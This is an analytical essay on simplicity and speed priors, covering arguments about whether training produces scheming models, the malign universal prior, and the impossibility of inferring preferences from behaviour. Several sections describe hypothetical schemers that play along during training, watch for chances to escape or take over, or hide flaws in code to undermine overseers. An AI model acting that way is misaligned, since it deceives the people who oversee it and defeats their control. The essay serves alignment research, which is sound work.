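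If every one of 2^50 concepts has a 50-bit address, no goal is simpler than any other, but the odds in favor of a schemer can still come close to a quadrillion to one because there are so many alternatives to the intended goal. If training has made the intended goal so prominent that its address takes only 3 bits, the odds are at most 7 to 1, whether schemers have a thousand possible goals or a quadrillion. So the number of possible goals does not by itself make scheming likely. The odds also depend on how many bits a trained network needs to point at what it was trained to do, and Carlsmith regards even rough estimates of this as very uncertain.

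Carlsmith has always relied more on what he calls the hazy counting argument than on the strict one. He argues that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a further reason to think training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope reply that a hazy argument for overfitting would have seemed just as plausible. Carlsmith accepts this, and thinks it would have been reasonable to give overfitting substantial weight before anyone had looked at the evidence.

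He imagines guessing where Bob ate on Saturday, in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing about Bob's tastes, one would lean towards Chinese. Learning that Bob had spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, would hardly change the guess, but evidence that he goes out of his way for Mexican food would change it a great deal. By the same reasoning, the fact that networks don't overfit is evidence against scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also works against schemers. A bias towards simple functions is a leading explanation for why networks don't overfit, and it might favour or disfavour schemers.

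The hazy argument survives the parody because it is only a reason not to dismiss scheming before examining how training works. It matters less as evidence about training comes in, and it can't support Hubinger's conclusion that schemers are the default. But its weakness doesn't support Belrose and Pope's conclusion that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. A figure that low needs positive evidence that training avoids schemers, not just the refutation of an argument for them. Belrose and Pope do mention some, including a tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which they think makes a sudden switch from good behaviour to bad unlikely. A schemer's goal and planning could stay the same through such a switch, however, so this tendency would not settle which goal the model has.

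## Charging for running time as well as length

In Hubinger's simplicity argument, a model's simplicity depends only on its length, so the time a schemer spends working out how to behave doesn't count against it. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the links between learning and data compression, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) conclude that Kolmogorov complexity alone is not an adequate foundation for a theory of learning on real computers. It sets no limit on how long the shortest program may run, and some of its useful properties fail when a limit is added.

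### Several ways to charge for time

The mildest remedy is a measure due to Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that output x,

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as one extra bit of program. The measure comes from a way of searching through all programs at once. In phase i of the search, each program p of at most i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, so short programs get more time than long ones. A program finishes by phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i.

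A speed prior turns this idea into weights on hypotheses. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, compare the original version, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, with a variant of their own. Up to a constant factor, the two give a string x these weights:

Schmidhuber's prior: the sum of 2^(−2|p|) / t(p) over all programs p that output x

The variant: the sum of 2^(−|p|) / t(p) over the same programs.

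Dividing by t(p) has the same effect as adding log₂ t(p) bits to the program, so the variant corresponds exactly to Levin's measure. Schmidhuber's version counts the length twice, which makes time matter less relative to length. Filan and colleagues proved that when their variant predicts a fully predictable sequence that some program can compute in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They also proved that no program can compute the variant itself in polynomial time.

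One measure used in the theory of computational hardness penalizes running time much more heavily. *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (Allender, Grochow and colleagues, 2017) uses KT, the minimum of |p| + T over programs p that can produce any requested bit of x within T steps. One extra step therefore adds as much to KT as one extra bit of program length.

Circuit size is the number of elementary logic gates needed to compute a function, so it doesn't involve programs. A circuit has no loops, so evaluating it takes time proportional to its number of gates, and a small circuit can't run for long. Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, build a prior on this measure. One version picks a size of g gates with probability 2^(−(g+1)) and then picks at random among the circuits of that size. The prior doesn't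 depend on a choice of universal computer, although it requires choosing a basic type of gate, which they argue makes little difference.

They also prove a limit on the errors of a learner that predicts each bit of a string with the smallest circuit that fits the bits so far. Leaving aside ties, where equally small circuits disagree, each error means that the smallest fitting circuit has to grow by at least one gate. The learner therefore makes at most as many such errors as there are gates in the smallest circuit for the whole string.

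### One function, two programs

A function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every 20-bit input has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a lookup table for it takes about a million bits. Finding an entry takes about 20 steps, one for each bit of the input. A 500-bit program might produce the same answers by searching for them, taking 100 million steps per answer.

| Measure | Lookup table | Search program | Favoured |
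|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,048,576 | 500 | Search |
| Length + log₂ of time (Levin) | 1,048,580 | 527 | Search |
| Twice the length + log₂ of time (Schmidhuber) | 2,097,156 | 1,027 | Search |
| Length + time (KT) | 1,048,596 | 100,000,500 | Table |
| Number of gates | About 52,000 | At least 100 million, at one gate per step | Table |

Because Levin's measure adds only the logarithm of running time, the search would have to take about 2^1,048,080 steps before the table scored better. A penalty of one bit per step reverses the ranking, but that rate is arbitrary too, and below about one bit for every 95 steps the search scores better again. We therefore can't tell which of these two programs training would produce from the claim that it favours programs that are "short and fast".

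The figure of 52,000 gates comes from two theorems, which *Separating Circuits* (2021) restates. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that nearly all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, and Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that no function needs many more. The search program doesn't reduce the number of gates, because a circuit that simulates it needs separate gates for every step. Wyeth and Sturtivant warn that a short program with a long running time may become a very large circuit. So a function with a 500-bit description could need almost as many gates as a function with no pattern.

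The two programs agree on every input, so the choice between them matters only to a learner that has seen just some of the answers. Suppose it has seen half. Under KT, a table of those 524,288 answers is still far simpler than a search that takes 100 million steps, but the other half of the table could contain anything. Unless some intermediate program is simpler still, a learner using KT can only guess the answers it hasn't seen. A learner using Levin's measure would select the search program and predict them all. Hubinger mentions this problem at the end of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where he says that almost every prior people write down to rule out deception ends up favouring something like a lookup table.

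### Reasoning agents inside short programs

The universal prior ignores running time. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this makes it "malign", because some of the short programs it favours contain agents who would want to manipulate anyone relying on its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument and the main objections to it.

Suppose someone uses the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate the universe from its beginning and read off the typing. The second takes far longer to run, but its code might be shorter, since the starting conditions of the universe may be simpler than those of one room. A third could simulate a different, simpler universe whose inhabitants are predicting what happens in ours.

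A very short program might be enough to specify such a universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a fixed rule. He allows about 4 bytes for the rule in a favourable language, 8 for a starting pattern that might eventually lead to intelligent life, and 2 for specifying which cell to read as the output. Allowing for error, he estimates a total of 10 to 1,000 bytes. Before an important decision, the predictor has to account for at least a million bytes of observations, so specifying the universe adds little by comparison.

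The inhabitants could work out that the history of that cell counts as a prediction in somebody's universal prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could use the cell to make correct predictions for a long time, which would keep their program's weight high, and then make a false one when an important decision depended on it.

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later turns malign must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the program doesn't have to specify the turn, because the agents arrive at their strategy by reasoning, which adds running time but not length. Hubinger's schemer saves bits in the same way.

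Xu also explains that such a program might outweigh a plain simulation of physics because the agents can concentrate on the cases that matter to them. He guesses they would care about one in a million to one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand of the decisions made there. That focus would give their program an advantage of roughly 30 to 40 bits in the universal prior. But nobody can calculate the lengths of the competing programs, so the claim that the agents' program would outweigh the simulation is a conjecture.

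The guarantee about mixtures of predictors limits how much error these agents could cause. If an honest predictor has a program of 5,000 bits, the total error of the universal prior exceeds that predictor's by at most 5,000 bits, however many malign programs there are. Agents who mispredicted often would soon lose their weight in the mixture. But the guarantee limits only the total error, so all the errors could fall on the few decisions that matter most. Christiano's argument is therefore consistent with the guarantee, and good average prediction might not be enough for safety.

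Opinions of the argument still differ. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, says it never made sense to him. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take it more seriously, though with many reservations. Solomonoff's predictor does not account for running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and Wyeth thinks an adversary could exploit this mistake.

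The implications for trained networks are much less clear. Christiano, in *Better priors as a safety problem*, says that fitting a neural network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, and that this is a problem for alignment. A reviewer of Xu's essay argues that the universal prior isn't essential, and that the danger comes from any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and judges them by how well they explain its own observations. Such a system might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and start serving whoever it thinks is running the simulation. The reviewer expects this to apply to speed priors and neural networks too, but gives an informal story rather than a formal analysis. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks the argument doesn't need the universal prior. A commenter on Wyeth's post is more doubtful,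 because any machine we could build would only approximate the universal prior, and the argument may not apply to an approximation.

The original version of the argument requires an enormous amount of computation. Xu suggests that a speed prior might reduce the agents' influence, but a penalty logarithmic in running time may have little effect. Levin's measure adds only about 166 bits for a simulation that runs for 10^50 steps, and a plain simulation of physics would also be penalized for a long running time. A penalty of one bit per step would rule out both. An ordinary network that answers after a few thousand steps cannot simulate a universe, so only a version of the argument in which the network itself does the reasoning could apply to it.

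### Whether scheming takes too much time

Hubinger accepts that a schemer's extra reasoning puts it at a disadvantage on speed. Carlsmith divides the extra work into three parts. A schemer has to decide to play along, and it has to keep checking whether it could escape or take over. It may also try to undermine its overseers in the meantime, for instance by hiding flaws in code, and would then have to avoid getting caught. He thinks the first part may be easy but is less sure about the second. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup under constant surveillance by police who control much of what the plotter knows and keep setting traps.

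People who worry most about schemers tend to expect the extra computation to be small, especially if the model is much more capable than its overseers. Carlsmith roughly estimates its size for a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 per cent of the available computation. He estimated that a simpler goal saves at most a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore guesses that the extra running time outweighs the saving in length, but other influences on training could easily outweigh both.

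This comparison of percentages makes sense if both resources matter because they could improve the model's score. Under a prior that charges in bits, the result depends on how one charges for time:

| Charge for time | Cost of ten extra steps in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the number of steps | 0.0014 bits |
| One bit per step in sequence | 10 bits |
| One bit per multiplication | About a billion bits |

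The last row assumes a trillion-parameter network that performs about one multiplication per parameter. Carlsmith put the saving from a simpler pointer at no more than 50 bits. A schemer that saved that much would win easily under the first charge, still win under the second, and lose overwhelmingly under the third. Levin's measure therefore offers almost no protection against schemers, even though it penalises their extra reasoning.

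Hubinger objects to relying on a preference for speed to prevent scheming, because a strong preference for speed would make models uncompetitive. He argues that developers build bigger models because the extra computation lets the models find simpler algorithms that work better. He also cites double descent, a pattern in which error on new examples falls as networks get bigger, rises to a peak around the size at which the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again. He treats the smallest network that fits the data as the one a speed prior would choose. In the translation experiment he describes, networks of about that size had the highest error on new examples. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior rather than a speed prior.

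This evidence is weaker than it looks. The smallest network has both the least computation and the fewest parameters, so the experiment counts as much against choosing models by parameter count as against choosing them by speed. Carlsmith reports another objection, from the researcher Rohin Shah, that current models don't fit all their training data anyway. The experiment also tests only the extreme policy of taking the smallest network that works, whereas a developer could favor speed only mildly.

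*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous post that draws on conversations with Hubinger, recommends a mild preference for faster programs. It compares three simplified examples. The honest program stores a good approximation of the intended goal and pursues it. The slow deceiver stores a very simple goal, and each time it runs, it has to work out that it should play along and what its designers want. The fast deceiver stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, such as whether anyone has factored a certain very large number.

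The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so any combined penalty on length and running time favors the honest program. The slow deceiver is shorter than the honest program if the intended goal is complicated enough, but it is always slower. Which of these two the penalty favors depends on whether storing a fact adds more to it than working the fact out again. The post's author guesses that storage usually adds less, because working out a fact by search also means considering several wrong candidates, but calls this intuition vague. Storage may add very little if the honest model only has to store a pointer to a concept it already represents.

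The author proposes a training procedure based on this comparison. Developers would give a model very little thinking time at first, and more only if it couldn't do the task. In theory, the honest program would succeed first, because a deceptive program has to do the same work and also decide to do it. This wouldn't guarantee a good goal, because the honest program may have learned one that matches the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The procedure only removes a reason for hiding a different goal.

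Limiting circuit size seems less promising. Hubinger has argued that even the smallest circuit for a task may be deceptive, though the post expresses some doubt about his proof. He later said he had once hoped a prior over circuits might rule out deceptive alignment, but no longer thought it would.

### Networks with a fixed running time

These comparisons assume that training chooses between faster and slower programs. In an exchange with Hubinger about counting arguments, Belrose denied this because deep learning adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed. Belrose concluded that the universal prior, speed priors and circuit priors are irrelevant to neural networks.

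Belrose is right about the running time of a single pass through an ordinary network. Every setting of the parameters takes the same number of steps, so a penalty on total time doesn't favor any of them. A schemer would use more of the available steps than an honest model, but it would take the same time to run. Hubinger had already said in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that speed in machine learning is "more of a hard cap" than a preference.

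A cap can still affect which algorithm a network learns. The 500-bit search program above takes 100 million steps, but Carlsmith's imagined network performs at most 10,000 per input, so it can't run the search in one pass, however short the program is. A million-bit table would fit easily into a trillion parameters. The comparison should therefore include only algorithms that fit within the available steps. Ten extra steps for scheming would usually fit, unless the task already needed nearly all 10,000.

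Hubinger replied to Belrose that one can easily restrict the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does. Belrose asked for an example. One possible example is counting parameter settings, as in the random-draw account of SGD, which favours algorithms that leave many parameters free to vary. Some theorems also connect the size of a network's weights to circuit size or program length. But an account based on free parameters doesn't by itself penalise running time, and the review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* says it is unclear how directly speed priors apply to neural networks.

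Belrose's objection is weaker for language models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model writes its reasoning in tokens, which are small pieces of text, and each token takes another pass through the network. If each pass takes 10,000 steps, a model that writes 10,000 tokens performs 100 million steps in sequence, as many as the search program. Each pass still has a fixed running time, but training can change the total by changing how much the model writes.

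Hubinger anticipated part of this in 2022 by distinguishing a limit on the longest time a model may take from a preference for a short time on each input. He suggested that written reasoning might create the second kind of pressure, since a model would tend to use the shortest chain of reasoning that solves each problem. Deception would then be wasted effort on easy problems, but he thought it might still be the easiest way to do well on hard ones, where the model has to reason at length anyway. He did not claim that a preference for short average times would lead to good performance on new examples.

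Whether this pressure exists depends on how developers score the model. If they reward only the final answer, additional reasoning carries no penalty until the model reaches its length limit. If they subtract a fixed amount for each token, the penalty grows linearly with running time. Carlsmith mentions a different way to make scheming harder: forcing models to plan in text that people can read instead of internally. A schemer would then risk exposure in addition to using extra time.

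A model with memory could avoid most of the penalty on running time. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* warns that a speed preference may have no effect on a model that keeps information from one training episode to the next, because the model can work out its strategy once and spread that computation over all later episodes. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion such as "do well in training" takes up space, much as a goal stored in the parameters does, so the penalty applies to length again instead of running time.

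## Why the simplest account of behaviour does not reveal an agent's goals

The case for deceptive alignment uses simplicity to predict which model will result from training. Researchers who want to infer a person's values instead start from observed behaviour and hope that the simplest account of it will show what that person wants. Only the observer selects for simplicity here, so the method works only if the right account of the person also happens to be the shortest.

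### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the inverse problem in 2000 to model how humans and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward that makes them behave well. They also noted that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a full list of what to do in each situation. Engineers have since used inferred rewards to guide self-driving vehicles in surroundings that the human demonstrators never drove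 through.

The usual methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, with or without some random noise, but people's mistakes are more systematic. In *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) imagines a superintelligent system watching people fail to find a cure for cancer. The system would be wrong to conclude that they don't want one, because their limited minds explain the failure. To avoid this error, it needs to model how people plan as well as what they want.

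Christiano thinks that explaining people's mistakes is the central difficulty. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person, so an assistant that is supposed to do better has to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. Researchers normally choose between models by their accuracy, which doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part.

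### Every reward fits every behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into theorems. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if

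p(R) = π.

The observer in their set-up already knows π completely and can learn nothing more from watching.

They first prove that every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair compatible with the agent's policy π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour therefore does not constrain the reward at all unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

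Two milder ambiguities were already known. Doubling every reward changes neither the best behaviour nor the order of preferences, so the first ambiguity is harmless. The second is that an observer who has seen an optimal agent in only a few environments may be unable to tell some rewards apart, but watching the agent in more environments solves this. More environments don't necessarily help if the agent makes mistakes, because any reward can still fit each new piece of behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

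Armstrong and Mindermann call this a No Free Lunch result, after a family of theorems in which no method does well if every possibility is allowed. They add a bound on the harm, from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. By this bound, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

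An assistant's policy cannot score well under both a reward and its negative. Suppose that total scores under some reward range from −1 to 1, and the policy scores x. It falls short of the best score by 1 − x. If the true reward is the negative of this one, the policy scores −x and falls short by 1 + x. The two shortfalls add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, which is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

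### Degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any

Preferring short programs usually rescues a learner from a No Free Lunch result, as it does in the addition experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same move doesn't work for planners and rewards. They construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, from the policy alone:

- A planner that ignores its reward and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything.
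- A greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.
- The negation of the greedy pair: a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.

The argument about length has two steps. Any compatible pair generates the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. So the policy can't be much more complex than the pair:

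K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁.

Anyone who has the policy can also build a degenerate pair from it with a few extra lines of code. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that compares the available actions. So

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

A degenerate pair is therefore at most c₁ + c₂ bits longer than any compatible pair, including the shortest. The constants are the same for every person, however complicated.

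For any planner p, the negated planner −p does with each reward what p would do with that reward's negative. Applying −p to −R therefore gives the same policy as applying p to R. If (p, R) is a sensible account of a person's behaviour, then (−p, −R) fits that behaviour just as well and is about the same length, but it attributes exactly the opposite goals to the person.

### A player who loses at chess

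Suppose that Anna keeps losing at chess. In one position she is choosing between three moves, which change the balance of material as follows, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9:

| Move | Immediate change | Change after the exchange that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Take a knight, and lose her queen | +3 | −6 |
| Castle | 0 | 0 |
| Give up a pawn, and win a rook | −1 | +4 |

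Anna takes the knight. A sensible account is that she wants to win material but looks only one move ahead. The negated account is that she wants to lose material, also looks only one move ahead, and picks the move that looks worst for that goal. On this account, each point of material lost counts as +1, so the three moves have immediate values of −3 (taking the knight), 0 and +1. She picks the lowest, which is taking the knight. The two accounts predict the same move in every other position too.

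An assistant that accepted one of these pairs and tried to maximise its reward would give Anna very different help:

| Account of Anna | The assistant's choice of move |
|---|---|
| Wants to win material, looks one move ahead | Give up the pawn |
| Wants to lose material, picks what looks worst for that | Take the knight |
| Has no preferences, always plays as she does | Any move |
| Wants to make exactly the moves she makes | Take the knight |
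| Wants to avoid exactly the moves she makes | Castle, or give up the pawn |

The second and fourth assistants agree here only because Anna has blundered. If her opponent had left a queen undefended and she were about to take it, the fourth assistant would let her and the second would stop her.

All five accounts predict every move correctly, so watching another thousand games wouldn't help an observer choose between them. Asking Anna wouldn't help either, because the policy covers what she says as well as how she plays. Under each account, saying "I was trying to win" can be one more action that the planner produces.

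### What the length argument leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems concern differences of a constant size, so they have the same problem that the invariance theorem leaves for any comparison of two particular hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could make the sensible pair the shortest by far, and they exclude such languages by definition. They call a language reasonable if it can convert any compatible pair into the degenerate pairs, or into its negation, by adding at most c bits, where c is a number that seems intuitively low enough.

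A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) complained that the submitted version gave no upper bound for the constant, which could be large. This matters because a constant of even a few hundred bits is decisive under the universal prior. If converting a sensible pair into a degenerate one adds 400 bits, the degenerate pair gets 2^400 times less weight, however long the agent's full policy is.

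The proof also doesn't establish which pair is shortest. If Anna's brain actually applied a one-move search to a wish to win, the shortest program for her policy might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines, so a strict preference for short programs would favour the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this is unlikely, and their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative. One argument is that any account of a person's biases needs a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair of planner and reward has to imply how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures, between people,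 and even within one person depending on the order of the questions. A particular division into planner and reward would then contain information about whoever made it, as well as about the policy. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule without finding one.

These are good reasons to think that a sensible pair is complex, but they don't establish the conjecture, which compares the pair with the shortest program for the person's behaviour. That program is presumably enormous too. The reviewer made a similar objection to the submitted version and was satisfied with the reply. Still, the theorem shows only that degenerate pairs are within a constant of the minimum complexity, and the claim that Occam's razor would select one is a guess supported by argument.

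The negation result is harder to avoid because it doesn't depend on the conjecture, and the constant is probably small, since it only has to cover two minus signs. It isn't clear which pair is longer, because engineers often write planners that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and such a program is already a negated pair. Anna plays the same way whether she maximises material won or minimises material lost, and the code is almost the same length, but an assistant that mistakes the cost for a reward will help her lose.

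Penalising running time doesn't change much. The greedy planner in the second degenerate pair has to run Anna's whole policy once for each legal move to find the one that earns the reward. With 30 legal moves, this adds about 5 bits under Levin's measure. If the penalty is one bit per step, it becomes 30 times larger. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann remove this difference by using a planner that reads the reward's source code, detects that it contains the policy, and runs the policy once. The pair with no preferences doesn't need this change because its planner never uses the reward. The negation of a sensible pair takes practically the same time to run as the original.

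The choice between two accounts of a person's preferences matters a great deal once somebody builds a machine to satisfy those preferences, even if both accounts make identical predictions. One might object that the argument proves too much, because the same constructions are available in physics, but there the choice has no practical effect. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, considers the theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle around in exact agreement with general relativity. Because the two theories make the same predictions, no observation could count against one without also counting against the other, and a physicist could use either.

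A commenter on the post gives an example. An AI might infer that a person who drinks a lot of coffee would prefer not to, and treat the drinking as a mistake. It might equally infer that the person wants heroin and treat not having tried it as the mistake, since anyone who tried heroin would start behaving as if they wanted it.

### Assumptions that people already share

People can work out what other people want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs, not derived from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong suggests that the ways people interpret each other's minds are similar enough to give a rough universal method for inferring preferences from behaviour, though the differences between them leave some uncertainty.

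There is disagreement about how much one has to assume to infer an agent's goals. In response to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument, a commenter argued that a few obvious constraints might be enough. He had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which seems to rule out the reward functions on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but that very many others are simpler than the sensible one. Adding enough examples to exclude them all more or less amounts to writing the sensible reward by hand.

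The chess case suggests that both have a point. Suppose we require Anna's planner to do better than random play at achieving her reward. If she usually beats a random player, this excludes the account on which she wants to lose, but not the greedy account, on which she gets exactly what she wants every time. Requiring the reward to be short, as another commenter proposed, excludes the greedy account too, because its reward contains her whole policy. But that commenter noticed that the two requirements together tend to find simple subgoals. Anna may be better at capturing pieces than at winning, and "capture pieces" is a short goal, so the requirements could select it. An assistant that then maximised captures would keep leading her into traps.

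The first constraint, that people do better than random, can also be false. Another participant asked what would happen if people's actions were making the future worse than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. A system that assumed the constraint held would have to infer that people wanted the worse future.

Much practical work assumes a particular form for the planner. In 2024 MIT News described a method that treats people's errors as the result of limited computation. The method estimates a person's "inference budget" from a few past actions. Researchers at MIT and the University of Washington used this estimate to infer people's destinations from their routes and to predict chess moves. An assumption like this yields the sensible account of Anna, because it rules out a player who searches well for bad moves. Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good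 enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be for designing a city or running a company.

### Learning people's mistakes from known goals

Another way to get information about the planner is to watch people whose goals are already known. Filan (2020) interviewed Rohin Shah about an attempt to learn people's biases and goals together. One of the two methods tried starts with examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward. Shah and his colleagues trained a network to predict the behaviour from the reward, then searched for the reward that would make the network predict a new example of behaviour.

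Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. In their main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, or pick up an object and place it somewhere. The training set contained 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. The demonstrations were often very bad. In one version of the pick-and-place task, the arm only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures scored 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal itself. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

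Some of the demonstrators consistently reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case the mirror image of the target. An observer who assumed they were competent would infer the opposite goal. The network could learn to correct for the error because its training data included the true targets. So labelled examples can distinguish a goal from its negation, which no amount of unlabelled behaviour can do.

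This result depends on new behaviour coming from the same distribution as the labelled behaviour. For Anna, one could pay a group of players to win, learn what kinds of mistakes they make, and use this to interpret her games. This would mislead us if she played to lose, perhaps to cheer up a child, and the training set contained no such games. The method also relies on the normative assumption that paid players want to win, although few people would object to it. Situations where everyone agrees on the goal are much harder to find for the decisions that people care about most.

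### Looking inside the agent

The theorems concern behaviour, so information about how an agent produces its behaviour might help identify its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only in the unlikely case that Bob holds the last two tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may like Bob, want him to win big, and be judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other in this hand, and both explain her decision.

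Suppose we could read the program in Alice's head. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and she stays in if the chance is above one half because she wants money. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour, and she stays in if the chance is *below* one half because she wants Bob and is trying to lose to him.

But this works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" means what it appears to mean. If the variable in the second program were Alice's estimate of Bob's chance of winning, staying in when it was low would be the choice of someone who wanted the money. We could check whether the variable rises or falls when Bob looks confident, but that would tell us whose chance it represents only if we assumed that Alice reads confidence roughly correctly, which is again an assumption about her rationality. Armstrong argues in *Anthropomorphisation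 vs value learning* that even an agent's full algorithm doesn't determine its reward or its planner.

Evidence from inside a system is more useful when its designers have built the world model and the value function as separate data structures. Steven Byrnes describes such systems in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. Their designers can locate each structure in memory even if they can't interpret its contents. In systems without this separation, planning may or may not develop, and nobody knows in advance where to look for a goal.

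Byrnes also questions whether the original problem makes sense for people. He agrees that no best fit exists, but he attributes this to the model because humans aren't agents pursuing a reward function, so there is no right way to describe them as if they were. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) takes a similar view because people don't seem to optimise very strongly for anything. Christiano also suspects that progress in cognitive science would show that the question is badly defined.

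Byrnes proposes building a predictive model of people without any labels, then giving it many labelled examples of what we ordinarily call wanting something, such as wanting to take a walk. The model could form a fuzzy concept of wanting from these examples, as a new factory worker learns what it means for a machine to be "playing up". This avoids the theorem because it doesn't involve inferring a planner-reward pair. It still relies on normative assumptions, since people must supply the labels. In practice, an assistant would also have to decide which of a person's many conflicting wants to serve.

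### Recent results, and what they assume

Some recent work seems to contradict Armstrong and Mindermann by showing that one can recover rewards almost completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard theorem. If the expert is "soft optimal", meaning that better actions are more probable in a precise way, and the observer knows how actions change the world, then expert behaviour determines the reward up to a change of the form

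r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)],

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, β the discount on future rewards, and Φ any bounded function of the state. Such a change alters when the rewards arrive without altering which behaviour is best. In chess it would be like paying Anna for reaching a strong position and taking the money back as she moves on.

This ambiguity is much smaller than the one between a goal and its negative, because assuming a soft-optimal expert fixes the planner in advance and leaves only the reward to infer. If Anna makes the same blunder in the same position every time, the method has to infer that she likes the result. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if the assumed decision model is wrong, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the agent's own. Schwarzer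 and colleagues cite a proof that in settings with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

Knowing both the goal and the planner may still not be enough to predict an agent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes an AI that always chooses what it believes is best, has a utility the observer can see, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients with varying blood pressure. The observer then tries to predict what the AI would choose if a second drug held patients' blood pressure at a fixed level.

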